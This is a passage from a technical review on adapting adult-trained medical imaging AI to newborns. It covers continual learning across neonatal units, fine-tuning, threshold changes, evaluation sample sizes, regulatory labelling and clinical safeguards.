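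Even a strong correlation would not prove that overlap reduced the error, since adversarial training could have changed both independently. A more direct experiment would alter the features. Researchers could calculate the average shift from newborn to adult features using 29 babies, add it to the features of the thirtieth, and let the rest of the network finish the reconstruction. They could repeat this for every baby and compare the results with those from a shift of the same size in a random direction. If only the shift towards adults reduced the error, overlap at that layer would be a likely cause of the improvement. If neither shift changed the image much, the layer probably has little influence on the output, and the overlap in its t-SNE plot cannot explain the better scores.

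## Adapting models with real newborn data

The best comparison for a method that works without newborn labels is a model trained on labelled newborn images. A large recent study of such a model concerns breathing tubes. Doctors check a tube's position on a chest X-ray because a tube that ends too high can slip out, and one that ends too low can leave one lung without air.

idw's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), an announcement on a German science news service, describes how Rao and colleagues adapted an adult model for this task, in work published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They trained it further at 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries, on 2,965 X-rays in all. On these babies, some of whom may have been older than 28 days, adult models were wrong by 4.30 cm on average. Adaptation at a single hospital reduced the error to 1.29 cm, and the full sequence reduced it to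 0.67 cm.

### One model, thirty hospitals

The X-rays never left their hospitals. Instead, the hospitals passed the model along, a procedure known as continual learning:

1. The first hospital receives the adult model and continues training it on its own labelled X-rays.
2. It sends the new weights, but no images, to the next hospital.
3. That hospital starts from these weights, trains on its own X-rays and passes the result on.
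4. The sequence ends when every hospital has had its turn.

An earlier study used the same procedure for adults in intensive care. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025) reports that the study covered 2,313 patients at 23 hospitals in 12 countries, and that each hospital supplied only about 50 images for training.

| Model | Mean error in adults | Mean error in neonatal units |
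|---|---|---|
| Original adult model | 1.64 cm | 4.30 cm |
| Adapted at one hospital | 1.25 cm | 1.29 cm |
| Trained at many hospitals in turn | 1.06 cm | 0.67 cm |

Adapting the model with data from one hospital removed 24% of the error in adults and 70% in babies. The adult study involved new hospitals but no new age group, so the difference suggests that most of the original error in babies came from their age and size. Adding data from the remaining hospitals cut the error by a further 15% in adults and 48% in babies. The additional neonatal units supplied both more X-rays and more varied ones, and these totals don't show how much each helped. Training on about 3,000 X-rays from a single unit would separate the two effects.

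A newborn's windpipe is about 4 to 5 cm long. The adult study measured the distance from the tip of the tube to the point where the windpipe divides. If the newborn errors refer to the same distance, a program that predicted 2 cm for every X-ray would be wrong by at most 3 cm for any tip inside the windpipe, which is less than the adult models' average error. Some of the improvement may therefore come just from learning how small newborns are. Multiplying the adult model's predictions by a fixed factor would be a useful baseline, because it needs very few newborn images.

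### Forgetting earlier hospitals

Each hospital trains the model only on its own images, so the ordinary training loss does not penalise new errors on images from earlier hospitals. The model can lose what it learned from those earlier images, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A model with a single weight shows why the order matters. Suppose that the data at hospital *k* favour the value $c_k$, and that training moves the weight a fraction *r* of the way towards it:

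$$\theta_k=(1-r)\,\theta_{k-1}+r\,c_k$$

After 30 hospitals, hospital *j* contributes $r(1-r)^{30-j}$ of the final weight, and the adult starting value contributes $(1-r)^{30}$. With *r* = 0.5, the last hospital contributes half and the first less than a billionth. With *r* = 0.1, the last contributes 10%, the first 0.5% and the adult starting value 4%. A smaller *r* preserves more of the earlier learning but adapts the model less to each new hospital.

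Elastic weight consolidation makes the steps small only where earlier hospitals need it. It adds a penalty to the loss $L_k$ at the current hospital:

$$L_k(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight *i* when the model arrives, $F_i$ measures how much that weight mattered for earlier data, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the single-weight example, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-c_k)^2$, the best new value is a fraction 1/(1 + γ*F*) of the way from the old value to $c_k$. A weight with γ*F* = 9 moves a tenth of the way, while one with *F* = 0 moves the whole way.

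*Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning* (2022) used this penalty for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model learned from four US patient populations in turn, 104,322 patients in total. The later hospitals kept the input layer frozen and received stored internal features of earlier patients to reuse in training. This preserves what the model learned earlier better than sharing only the weights might, but information derived from individual patients leaves the hospital.

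Forgetting adult data does little harm if hospitals keep the original model for adult patients, but forgetting data from the first neonatal units would matter more. Developers can check for this by testing the final model on X-rays held out from training at every unit. If the error at an early unit is higher than it was just after training there, that suggests forgetting.

A held-out-hospital test estimates how well the model would work at a new hospital that has no labelled images of its own. Developers leave one hospital out of the training sequence, train the model at the others and test it at the one left out. Tests at the hospitals that took part in training cannot provide this estimate, because the model has already adjusted to their equipment and patients. Repeating the sequence in several random orders would show how much the result depends on which hospital came last.

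### Fine-tuning and mixed retraining

Developers have simpler options when all the images can be stored in one place. Fine-tuning continues training an adult model on children's images alone, while mixed retraining uses both adult and children's images. Laborie and colleagues report several such experiments. Their review excluded studies that tested only retrained models, so these examples show what retraining can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

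Kumar and colleagues trained a network to outline organs on CT scans using only adult data, and its Dice scores were as low as 0.07 at ages 0 to 2. A network trained on both adults and children scored at least 0.79 for every organ in every age group from 0 to 16, and one trained only on children scored at least 0.78. The mixed network matched the adult-only one on adults, with scores of 0.84 to 0.95. The children's data came from 459 scans, 50 of which were used for testing.

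Chatterjee and colleagues adapted TotalSegmentator, a widely used program for outlining organs on CT scans, to patients aged 0 to 16. They fine-tuned the adult model and also trained a new model on children's scans alone, then tested both on 64 scans. Both significantly outperformed the adult model on every organ, with improvements of 47–66% for the adrenal glands and 79% for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The two methods did not differ significantly, so starting from adult weights brought no measurable advantage when about 295 children's scans were available for training, though it might still help a team that has only 20.

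For the duodenum, the adult model's score was 30% lower in children than in adults. An improvement of 79% from that level would put the adapted models about 25% above the original adult score (0.70 × 1.79 ≈ 1.25). Differences in anatomy cannot explain why a model would do better on children than the original did on adults. The adapted models probably also learned how the experts who labelled the children's scans draw the duodenum, whose borders are hard to see. Retraining on target labels corrects such annotation shifts along with differences in anatomy, so its gains overstate the effect of age.

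A brain-segmentation network called SLANT shows the cost to adults. Bermudez and colleagues retrained it in two ways.

| Training | Dice, ages 2–4 | Dice, adults |
|---|---|---|
| Original adult model | 0.82 | 0.715 |
| Further training on children only | 0.90 | 0.698 |
| Further training on children and adults | 0.89 | 0.704 |

The version trained on both adults and children lost about a third less accuracy on adults than the version trained only on children, and scored 0.01 lower on children. Its advantage on adults was only 0.006, although Laborie and colleagues describe it as preserving adult accuracy. The 0.01 difference on children is also too small to rely on, because the test set included only six of the 30 children.

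Mixing adult and child data can also worsen results for the youngest patients. In Rajaraman and colleagues' study of outlining lungs on chest X-rays, a network trained only on children scored 0.93 on patients under two, while versions also trained on adults scored at most 0.88. Adult data did no harm for patients aged two and over. The youngest test group was small, but the pattern is plausible because when adult images greatly outnumber infant ones, the network can reduce its average loss while still doing badly on infants. Showing it infant images more often during training might prevent this.

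Real examples can also improve a program that doesn't use a neural network. Candemir and colleagues gave their older lung-outlining program new stored shapes from children. Its Dice score rose from 0.37 to 0.86 in children under 2, from 0.83 to 0.93 at ages 2 to 10, and by less than 0.01 in older children. The gain was largest in the youngest children, whose anatomy differs most from an adult's.

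### Changing the alarm threshold

Hospitals usually cannot retrain commercial software, but some products let them change the threshold score that triggers an alarm. In their later study of adult chest X-ray software, Shin and colleagues chose new thresholds using 2,630 X-rays of patients under 18 and tested them on 4,727 others. They lowered the threshold from the standard 15% to 14% for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), 11% for pneumothorax and 6% for fluid around the lung.

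Lowering the threshold from 15% to 11% raised sensitivity to pneumothorax at age two or under only from 0.5 to 0.6, so four of every ten cases still scored below the threshold. Catching those four would require an even lower threshold, which would also flag more healthy children.

Changing the threshold doesn't change how the software ranks the X-rays, so it cannot improve the AUROC. It works well when children's scores are all too low but still separate sick from healthy patients. If the software gives a sick infant a lower score than many healthy ones, only new training or a better input image can help. Part of the problem may be that one threshold had to work for everyone under 18. A threshold chosen on infants alone might catch more cases, with a known increase in false alarms.

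### Rough labels for newborn brains

Omidi followed the two label-free skull-stripping methods with a weakly supervised one, which adds newborn scans with rough brain labels to adversarial training because exact labels are slow to draw by hand. *Improving skull-stripping for infant MRI via weakly supervised domain adaptation using adversarial learning* (Omidi, Shamaei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method improved on existing ones in both the Dice coefficient and the Hausdorff distance.

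In general form, such a method gives the network three terms to minimise:

$$L_{\text{adult}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{newborn}}-\lambda L_d$$

The first term compares the model's outputs for adult data with exact labels, the second compares its outputs for newborn data with rough labels, and the third is the adversarial term. The weight α sets how much the rough labels count.

Even crude labels supply information that a domain discriminator cannot. Adversarial training may match the features of newborn scalp to those of adult brain. Training on a rough outline of the newborn brain prevents this, because the outline labels most of the brain's interior and most of the scalp correctly.

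Errors in rough labels matter mainly at the boundary. They partly cancel during training if some outlines are too large and others too small, but if all of them are too large, the network learns to draw outlines that are too large. If a newborn brain is modelled as a sphere with a radius of 45 mm, an outline that is uniformly 1 mm too far out encloses 6.8% more volume and gives a Dice score of 0.967. That loss of 0.033 is larger than the 0.025 gap between the first label-free method (0.916) and SynthStrip (0.941) on the same newborns.

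Software can also produce the rough labels. Dibble, Savardi and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation*, used Infant FreeSurfer to label 677 scans of children aged 0 to 2. Their network, LODi, has two levels. The lower level processes a coarse version of the scan and learns the general layout of the brain from 1,049 adult scans. The researchers then freeze this level and train the upper level, which adds fine detail, on infant scans.

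LODi was more robust than the same network trained only on infants when tested on 30 scans from two outside datasets, one covering ages 0 to 15 months and the other 0 to 3 weeks. This is direct evidence that adult data can still help when hundreds of infant scans are available. The TotalSegmentator result was different, perhaps because its test children came from the same collection as the training data, where general knowledge matters less.

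LODi also beat two existing programs on most brain structures, but this comparison favours LODi. Infant FreeSurfer produced the reference labels for both training and testing, so LODi had learned to reproduce its labelling patterns, including its errors, and the other programs had not. The comparison with the infant-only network is fairer because both networks were trained on the same labels. Dibble and colleagues excluded premature infants, so their results may not hold for many babies in intensive care.

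Models trained on fully labelled infant scans give a rough idea of what is attainable. In *Fast Infant MRI Skullstripping with Multiview 2D Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jog and Grant (2019) trained three networks, one for each slicing direction, and combined their outputs. They reached a mean Dice of 0.97 at ages 0 to 18 months. Their test scans differed from Omidi's, so the gap between 0.97 and the label-free scores does not measure the value of labels.

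Adapting a model need not take many labelled scans. *Boosting Skull-Stripping Performance for Pediatric Brain Images* (2024) describes a version of SynthStrip built from 57 labelled scans at ages 0 to 56 months, including 18 from a newborn dataset and 10 from an atlas project. The developers generated many synthetic images from each label map. Outlining 57 brains from scratch, at eight hours per scan, would still take about 456 hours, or more than 11 working weeks. The developers avoided most of this work by pooling existing labels.

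### More varied data for reconstruction

Reconstruction requires no hand-drawn labels, so collecting real newborn training data takes scanner time instead of expert time. The baby has to lie still for the full scan.

Without newborn scans, developers can add other kinds of MRI data to the training set. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, trained reconstruction networks on mixtures of scanners, body parts and contrasts. The mixtures reduced the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar scans, though often without eliminating it, and did not reduce accuracy on familiar ones.

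Moore and colleagues' 2026 results fit this pattern, although edited copies of adult scans add only a narrow kind of diversity. At R = 4, adding the copies raised SSIM on newborns from 0.866 to 0.895, still well below the mixed model's 0.940 on adults. PSNR on adults did not fall; it was 38.03 dB without the copies and 38.37 dB with them.

### Comparing the options

The table shows what each approach requires and has achieved, but it cannot be used to rank the approaches because the studies differ in task, age range and test data.

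| Approach and task | Data from children | Result in children | Effect on adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold, pneumothorax on X-rays | 2,630 labelled X-rays, under 18 | Sensitivity 0.5 to 0.6, age two or under | None if adults keep the old threshold |
| Training at hospitals in turn, breathing tubes | 2,965 labelled X-rays, neonatal units | Error 4.30 to 0.67 cm | At risk from forgetting |
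| Mixed retraining, organs on CT | Up to 409 labelled scans, ages 0–16 | Lowest organ Dice 0.07 to at least 0.79, ages 0–2 | No significant change |
| Mixed retraining, brain regions on MRI | About 24 labelled scans, ages 2–4 | Dice 0.82 to 0.89 | Dice falls by 0.011 |
| Inversion and adversarial training, skull-stripping | 5 unlabelled newborn scans | Dice 0.079 to 0.916, newborns | No loss |
| Edited scans and adversarial training, reconstruction at R = 4 | None | SSIM 0.866 to 0.924, newborns | PSNR falls by 2.7 dB |

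Labelled data brought large gains wherever the adult model had failed badly. A few unlabelled scans can sometimes work nearly as well, as in skull-stripping, but label-free methods have had no comparable success in tasks where the meaning of a finding changes with age.

The most obvious missing comparison is in reconstruction, where Moore and colleagues trained no network on newborns. They could do this without new scans by dividing their 30 babies into five groups of six, then testing the adult model on each group after fine-tuning it on the other 24 babies. Each baby's score would then come from a network that had never trained on that baby, and could be compared directly with the mixed-adversarial model's score.

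Repeating the experiment with 3, 6 and 12 babies for training would show how accuracy grows with the amount of newborn data. If fine-tuning on six babies matched the mixed-adversarial model, for example, the label-free remedies would help about as much as six complete newborn scans. The experiment could also combine fine-tuning with the edited adult scans, to test whether augmentation still helps when real data are available. Because all 30 babies came from one hospital, the fine-tuned networks would also adapt to its scanner, so a fair test would need newborns from a second hospital.

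The breathing-tube task already has a model trained on newborns, so it would allow the opposite comparison. Researchers could shrink adult X-rays to newborn proportions, add unlabelled newborn X-rays for adversarial training, and test the resulting model at the same units. If the method helped but could not replace labels, the error would fall between 4.30 and 0.67 cm, and its position in that range would show how much of the improvement depends on labels.

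## Evidence needed before clinical use in newborns

A study of a model on newborn scans may support any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The method improves average scores | Scores for the same babies with and without the method, and a paired statistical test |
| The model is accurate enough for a stated task in a stated group | A limit on failures, set in advance, and a test on enough babies from that group at hospitals that supplied no training data |
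| Using the model benefits patients | A comparison of patients' outcomes with and without the model, preferably in a randomised trial |

The reconstruction experiment by Moore and colleagues suggests that average scores do not establish clinical accuracy. They compared their models scan by scan, which can detect very small differences. At R = 8, the mixed-adversarial model's PSNR was significantly lower than the mixed model's, but only by 0.13 dB, or about 3% more squared error, which a radiologist would be unlikely to notice. The SSIM gain at R = 8 was also statistically significant, yet a neonatal specialist judged the images inadequate for clinical interpretation. Greater overlap between adult and newborn features does not establish clinical accuracy either.

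An accurate model may still not help patients. A faster scan benefits a baby only if it leads, for example, to less sedation or fewer repeat scans. If a hospital sedates 30% of babies for MRI, a randomised trial would need about 300 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. A model can also do harm by changing a hospital's workflow. Laborie and colleagues report that the American College of Radiology warned in 2022 about adult-trained software that sorts scans by urgency. Such software could give important findings in children a low priority and so delay their care.

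### How many babies a test needs

Before testing a model, researchers have to define a failure, for example a brain outline with a Dice score below 0.8. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* babies is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Babies tested without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
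|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Omidi and colleagues tested their first skull-stripping network on five newborns, and Moore and colleagues tested reconstruction on 30. Even if a network succeeded in all five babies, it could still fail in almost half of all newborns. With no failures among 30 babies, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 10%, and a single failure would raise it to about 15%.

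The formula assumes that the tested babies are a random sample of the babies doctors will use the model on. Results from thirty babies at one hospital are weak evidence of the failure rate on another hospital's scanner. Testing more slices from the same babies does not help, because the slices are not independent.

Rare diseases require much larger tests. If a disease affects 1% of newborns, a test on 1,000 babies will include about ten cases. A model that detects all ten could still have a true sensitivity of only 74%. Researchers can include more babies with the disease to measure sensitivity, but they need a separate, representative sample to find out how often an alarm is correct.

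### Results for separate groups

An average over all newborns can hide failure in a small group, much as averages over all children have hidden failure in infants. At least four characteristics could affect accuracy:

- **Gestational age.** Because the brain develops from week to week, researchers should report both the age at birth and the age at the scan. A baby born at 28 weeks and scanned at 40 weeks may differ from one born at 40 weeks.
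- **Weight.** In a smaller baby, each voxel covers a larger share of an organ, and an error of a few millimetres in the position of a tube matters more.
- **Scanner.** Field strength, receiver coil and settings all affect contrast and noise.
- **Disease.** A model that works on healthy brains may fail on a brain with enlarged ventricles or bleeding, which is where doctors most need it.

Testing each group separately takes many babies. To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate in one group is below 5%, hospitals would have to test it on 59 babies without a failure. Three ranges of gestational age and two scanners make six groups, which would require 354 babies. Few newborn units could collect that many complete raw scans alone. Hospitals could pool their scans or limit a model's approved use to the groups in which they have tested it.

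### Lesions that image scores miss

A reconstruction network can erase a real lesion or create a false one with almost no effect on the usual scores, such as SSIM. For example, a lesion of 6 × 6 pixels in a slice of 256 × 256 pixels is 3 mm across if each pixel measures 0.5 mm. SSIM compares 62,500 patches of 7 × 7 pixels in this slice, and only 144 of them include any part of the lesion. Even if erasing the lesion lowered the score of each of these 144 patches from 1 to 0, the SSIM of the slice would fall by only 0.0023.

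Moore and colleagues also averaged the scores of all the slices in a scan. If the lesion appeared in one slice out of 30, missing it would lower the SSIM of the whole scan by less than 0.0001. Scores at R = 4 had a standard deviation of 0.027 between babies, so nobody could detect the missing lesion from the score. A false lesion of the same size would have an equally small effect.

Researchers have to count lesions directly. Experts would first mark every lesion on complete scans of babies with and without disease. Radiologists who don't know the diagnoses or the experts' marks would then mark the lesions they find on the reconstructed images. Researchers should report how many lesions the radiologists missed and how many they marked falsely, by size and type. The same radiologists should also read the complete scans on another day, because radiologists overlook some lesions even on good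 images.

Nagaraj, Dillman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of T2W FLAIR MR image quality using artificial intelligence image reconstruction*, made a simpler check of this kind. They processed the raw data from 50 children's brain scans with both the standard Philips method and a deep-learning one. The standard images showed an abnormality or a harmless variant in 21 children, and the deep-learning images also showed all of these findings. Neither of the two radiologists found anything on the deep-learning images that was absent from the standard ones.

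By the formula above, these results are compatible with true rates of up to 13% for lost findings and 6% for invented findings. The radiologists also knew which images came from the network. The study excluded children under two, and the median age was 12, so it provides no direct evidence about newborns.

### Why a real fast scan is a different test

Moore and colleagues deleted k-space lines from complete scans, a method called retrospective undersampling. It differs from a real fast scan in several ways.

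If a complete scan takes four minutes and a fast one takes one minute, a baby who moves in the third minute spoils only the complete scan. When researchers simulate a fast scan by deleting lines from the complete one, the remaining lines still come from all four minutes and include the movement, which makes the task too hard. The simulation may also make the task too easy, because researchers tend to leave out scans with strong motion, so the test set contains mostly calm babies.

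A fast scan has fewer k-space lines to record and may also record them in a different order. The order affects contrast and sharpness because, in the T2-weighted method that Moore and colleagues used, the scanner records several lines after each excitation pulse, while the signal fades. Deleting lines from a completed scan preserves the original order.

Testing on scans that are actually accelerated requires a second, complete scan of each baby for comparison. If the baby moves between the two, the images will not match pixel by pixel, and SSIM and PSNR become unreliable. Radiologists would have to compare the diagnoses they reach from each scan instead. Moore and colleagues call for such tests.

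*Deep learning improves image quality in motion-robust and sedation-free pediatric brain MRI* (Baz, Bendella and colleagues, 2026) compared fast and routine scans of the same 62 patients, aged 0 to 17. The fast scan took about 20 seconds, and a Philips network cleaned up and sharpened the images. The routine scan took about three to five minutes. Among the 33 awake patients, the fast images mostly had fewer motion artefacts, and lesions were about equally visible on both scans. Among the 29 sedated patients, who lay still, the routine images were better.

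The awake patients were all at least five years old, so any infants were in the sedated group, whose ages ranged from 0 to 10 and for whom the fast scan had no advantage. Newborns who sleep naturally during a scan may move more than sedated children, so neither group's results are a good guide to how the method would work in these newborns.

### Commercial reconstruction in infants

Hospitals already use deep-learning reconstruction from scanner manufacturers. According to Nagaraj and colleagues, developers train these programs mostly or entirely on adult scans. In the most relevant test for newborns, *Deep learning-enhanced zero echo time silent brain magnetic resonance imaging in infants*, Rhee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 78 babies from a neonatal intensive care unit at a hospital in Seoul. The babies were born at about 29 weeks on average and scanned at a postmenstrual age of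 about 39 to 40 weeks, close to their due dates, so many were older than 28 days.

Forty babies had a nearly silent type of scan without sedation, after staff fed and wrapped them so that they would fall asleep. Silent scans have more random variation in brightness, which a prototype network from GE HealthCare reduced. The other 38 babies had a conventional scan under sedation. Three radiologists rated the images from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent).

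| Images | Mean overall quality |
|---|---|
| Silent scan, standard reconstruction | 2.5 |
| Silent scan, deep-learning reconstruction | 3.3 |
| Conventional scan under sedation | 3.1 |

The comparison between the two reconstructions is convincing because both used the same raw data from the same babies. The comparison with sedated babies is weaker because their scans dated from 2022 and the silent scans from 2024, and the two groups also differed in sedation, type of scan and image filter. Finding no significant differences between groups of about 40 also does not prove that the images are equally good.

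The study could not show whether the network erases or invents lesions. Fourteen of the 40 babies had known lesions, and the radiologists were told where the lesions were before rating how clearly they could see them. The network did not make the lesions significantly more or less visible.

These results are consistent with the poor images that Moore and colleagues obtained at R = 8. GE's network removes noise and ringing artefacts and sharpens edges, without having to supply seven-eighths of the k-space lines from what it has learned about brains. Its task probably depends less on adult anatomy, which may be why it works on babies.

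### US and European rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices, including software, companies may sell. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, explain that the labelling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age. The law also sets no separate standard of evidence for children, so FDA reviewers decide case by case. For devices, the agency counts everyone under 22 as a paediatric patient, so a "paediatric" test could include only teenagers and young adults.

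*US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) examined the public documents for 876 AI devices brought to market by March 2024 and found that the labels of 149 explicitly included patients under 18.

| Reported test data | Devices labelled for children |
|---|---|
| Included children | 28 (19%) |
| Adults only | 22 (15%) |
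| No clear information | 99 (66%) |

Manufacturers do not have to state whether they tested a device on children, so some of the 99 devices may have been tested on them, but a doctor cannot tell from these documents. Even the 28 devices whose test data included children may not have been tested on newborns.

Zapotoczny and colleagues counted 952 devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. Only 42 had labels that specified ages between 0 and 17, and another 102 had general labels such as "all ages". None of those 102 listed a registered clinical trial that could show whether the company had tested the device on children. The labels of 565 devices did not mention age. Only three devices had labels that named a narrow group such as fetuses or newborns, although some others covered newborns with a numerical range such as 0 to 12 months.

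Doctors may also use a device off-label, meaning outside its authorised ages or purposes. Policywise's *Beyond the label* (2026) describes off-label use of drugs and devices as already widespread in children's medicine, and AI devices as the fastest-growing area of such use.

In January 2025, the FDA published a draft of its guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers AI devices from design to use in hospitals. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reports that the draft deals with risks, data and user interfaces, among other subjects. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's planned guidance, which has lower priority than the A-list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for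 the 2027 fiscal year.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is more explicit about patient groups. It requires manufacturers to specify the intended patients in the instructions for use, support the intended purpose with clinical evidence, and keep collecting data after release. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be trained and tested on data that sufficiently represent the people on whom they will be used. Neither law sets a minimum number of newborns. Zapotoczny and colleagues found no comparable database outside the United States, so there is no European count to compare with the American figures.

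### Feeding-tube software for "adult and pediatric patients"

A paediatric label may give little information about newborns, as a clearance that GE HealthCare announced in November 2026 shows. Murphy (2026), in *FDA clears GE HealthCare's imaging-AI feeding tube detection software*, reports that Critical Care Suite 3.0 finds feeding tubes on X-rays from mobile machines and is the first version of the software to cover children. *FDA Clears GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite 3.0 Software* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) also describes it as being for adult and paediatric patients.

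The clearance letter and summary from the FDA (2026), dated April, omit the version number but describe software with the same function and sensitivity (99.2%). The FDA permits its use in "both adult and pediatric patients" and sets no lower age limit, so newborns are included.

GE developed the software on more than 12,000 images and tested it on 954 others from five sites in North America and the United Kingdom. The test patients ranged from newborns to people over 65, and the images included "babygrams", single X-rays that show most of a baby's body. This is better evidence than many paediatric labels have, but the summary doesn't include the number of newborns or separate results for them.

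The overall sensitivity doesn't show how well the software works in newborns. If newborns supplied 2% of the images with a tube, and the software found every tube in older patients, it could have missed 40% of the newborns' tubes and still reached an overall sensitivity of 99.2%. The average error in locating the tip of the tube was 1.8 mm, which would be very good for an adult, but the figure for newborns could be different. Nothing in the summary suggests that the software does badly on newborns, but one extra row of results for them would settle the question.

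The software is meant to support the usual checks, so staff who rely on it for a newborn still need someone qualified to read the X-ray.

### Safeguards around a model

An age limit is the simplest safeguard. The software can read the date of birth stored with the image and stop, or show a warning, if the patient is outside the age range in which researchers have tested it. For babies born early, the limit should use postmenstrual age. Image files often do not record how early a baby was born, so staff may have to enter this.

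The software can also check whether a scan resembles its training data. One method describes each scan by a vector of features *z* and measures its distance *D* from the training scans, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

If the features are uncorrelated, *D²* is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A scan 3 standard deviations from the mean on one feature, 4 on another, and at the mean on the rest has a distance of 5. The developer chooses a limit that few familiar scans exceed, and the software sends any scan beyond it to a person.

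Domain-adversarial training can undermine this check, because a detector that uses the aligned features may classify a newborn scan as familiar even when the network performs poorly on it. The detector should therefore use the original image or features from a separate network. Even then, it detects only unusual scans, and the model can also fail on scans that look ordinary.

Reconstruction allows a more direct check. The software can withhold a few of the recorded k-space lines, reconstruct the image without them, and compare the network's prediction for those lines with the real measurements. A large difference would reveal a poor reconstruction, and the check doesn't require a complete reference scan. But a small lesion contributes little to any one line, so the check could easily miss a lesion that the network has erased.

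In a silent trial, the model processes new scans at a hospital, but the staff treating the patients do not see its output. Researchers later compare the output with the final diagnoses. This tests the model on the hospital's own scanner and ordinary mix of patients without putting anyone at risk from its errors. The trial cannot show whether the model benefits patients, because the model does not affect any decisions.

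Silent trials of rare conditions take time. If a unit scans 300 babies a year and 5% of them have the condition, it sees 15 cases a year. To show a sensitivity above 90%, the model has to detect 29 cases without missing one, so the unit would need about two years. Five similar hospitals could finish in about five months.

Monitoring has to continue after release, because a new coil or a software update can change the images. The FDA's letter to GE lists adverse event reporting among the company's legal duties, but staff can report a missed lesion only if someone notices it. Hospitals could have a radiologist re-read a random sample of newborn scans each month, including scans where the model found nothing, and record the results by gestational age.

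If every hospital retrains a model on its own newborns, as in the breathing-tube study, the version in use is no longer the one that regulators reviewed. Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can agree with the agency in advance on which changes it will make and how it will test them. Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest using such plans to extend devices to children step by step, with further data collection after release.

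### The cost of excluding newborns

Strict requirements can also harm newborns. Rhee and colleagues note that sedation and anaesthesia may damage the developing brain, so delaying a method that makes scans quieter or faster could expose more newborns to that risk. Zapotoczny and colleagues warn that demands for more evidence raise costs and may discourage companies from developing products for children. Doctors would then have to choose between off-label use and less well-tested alternatives. The FDA already takes a median of 162 days to review devices labelled for specific ages under 18, compared with 134 days for others.

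The amount of evidence needed should depend on what happens when the model is wrong. If a skull-stripping network fails in a research study, a researcher can usually see the bad outline and correct it, so a modest test on each age group and scanner may be enough. Software that decides which newborn scans a radiologist reads first needs far stronger evidence, because a sick baby whose scan it ranks last may wait for treatment without anyone knowing that the ranking caused the delay.

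Reconstruction falls between these cases, and the risk depends on how much data the scanner leaves out. In the study by Rhee and colleagues, the scanner recorded the data for a standard image, and the network produced a second image from the same data. A radiologist can check any doubtful spot in the second image against the standard one. Hospitals could reasonably start using such a network on newborns while they collect lesion-level results. At R = 8, a standard reconstruction would be too poor for this check, so the radiologist would have to rely on the network's image.
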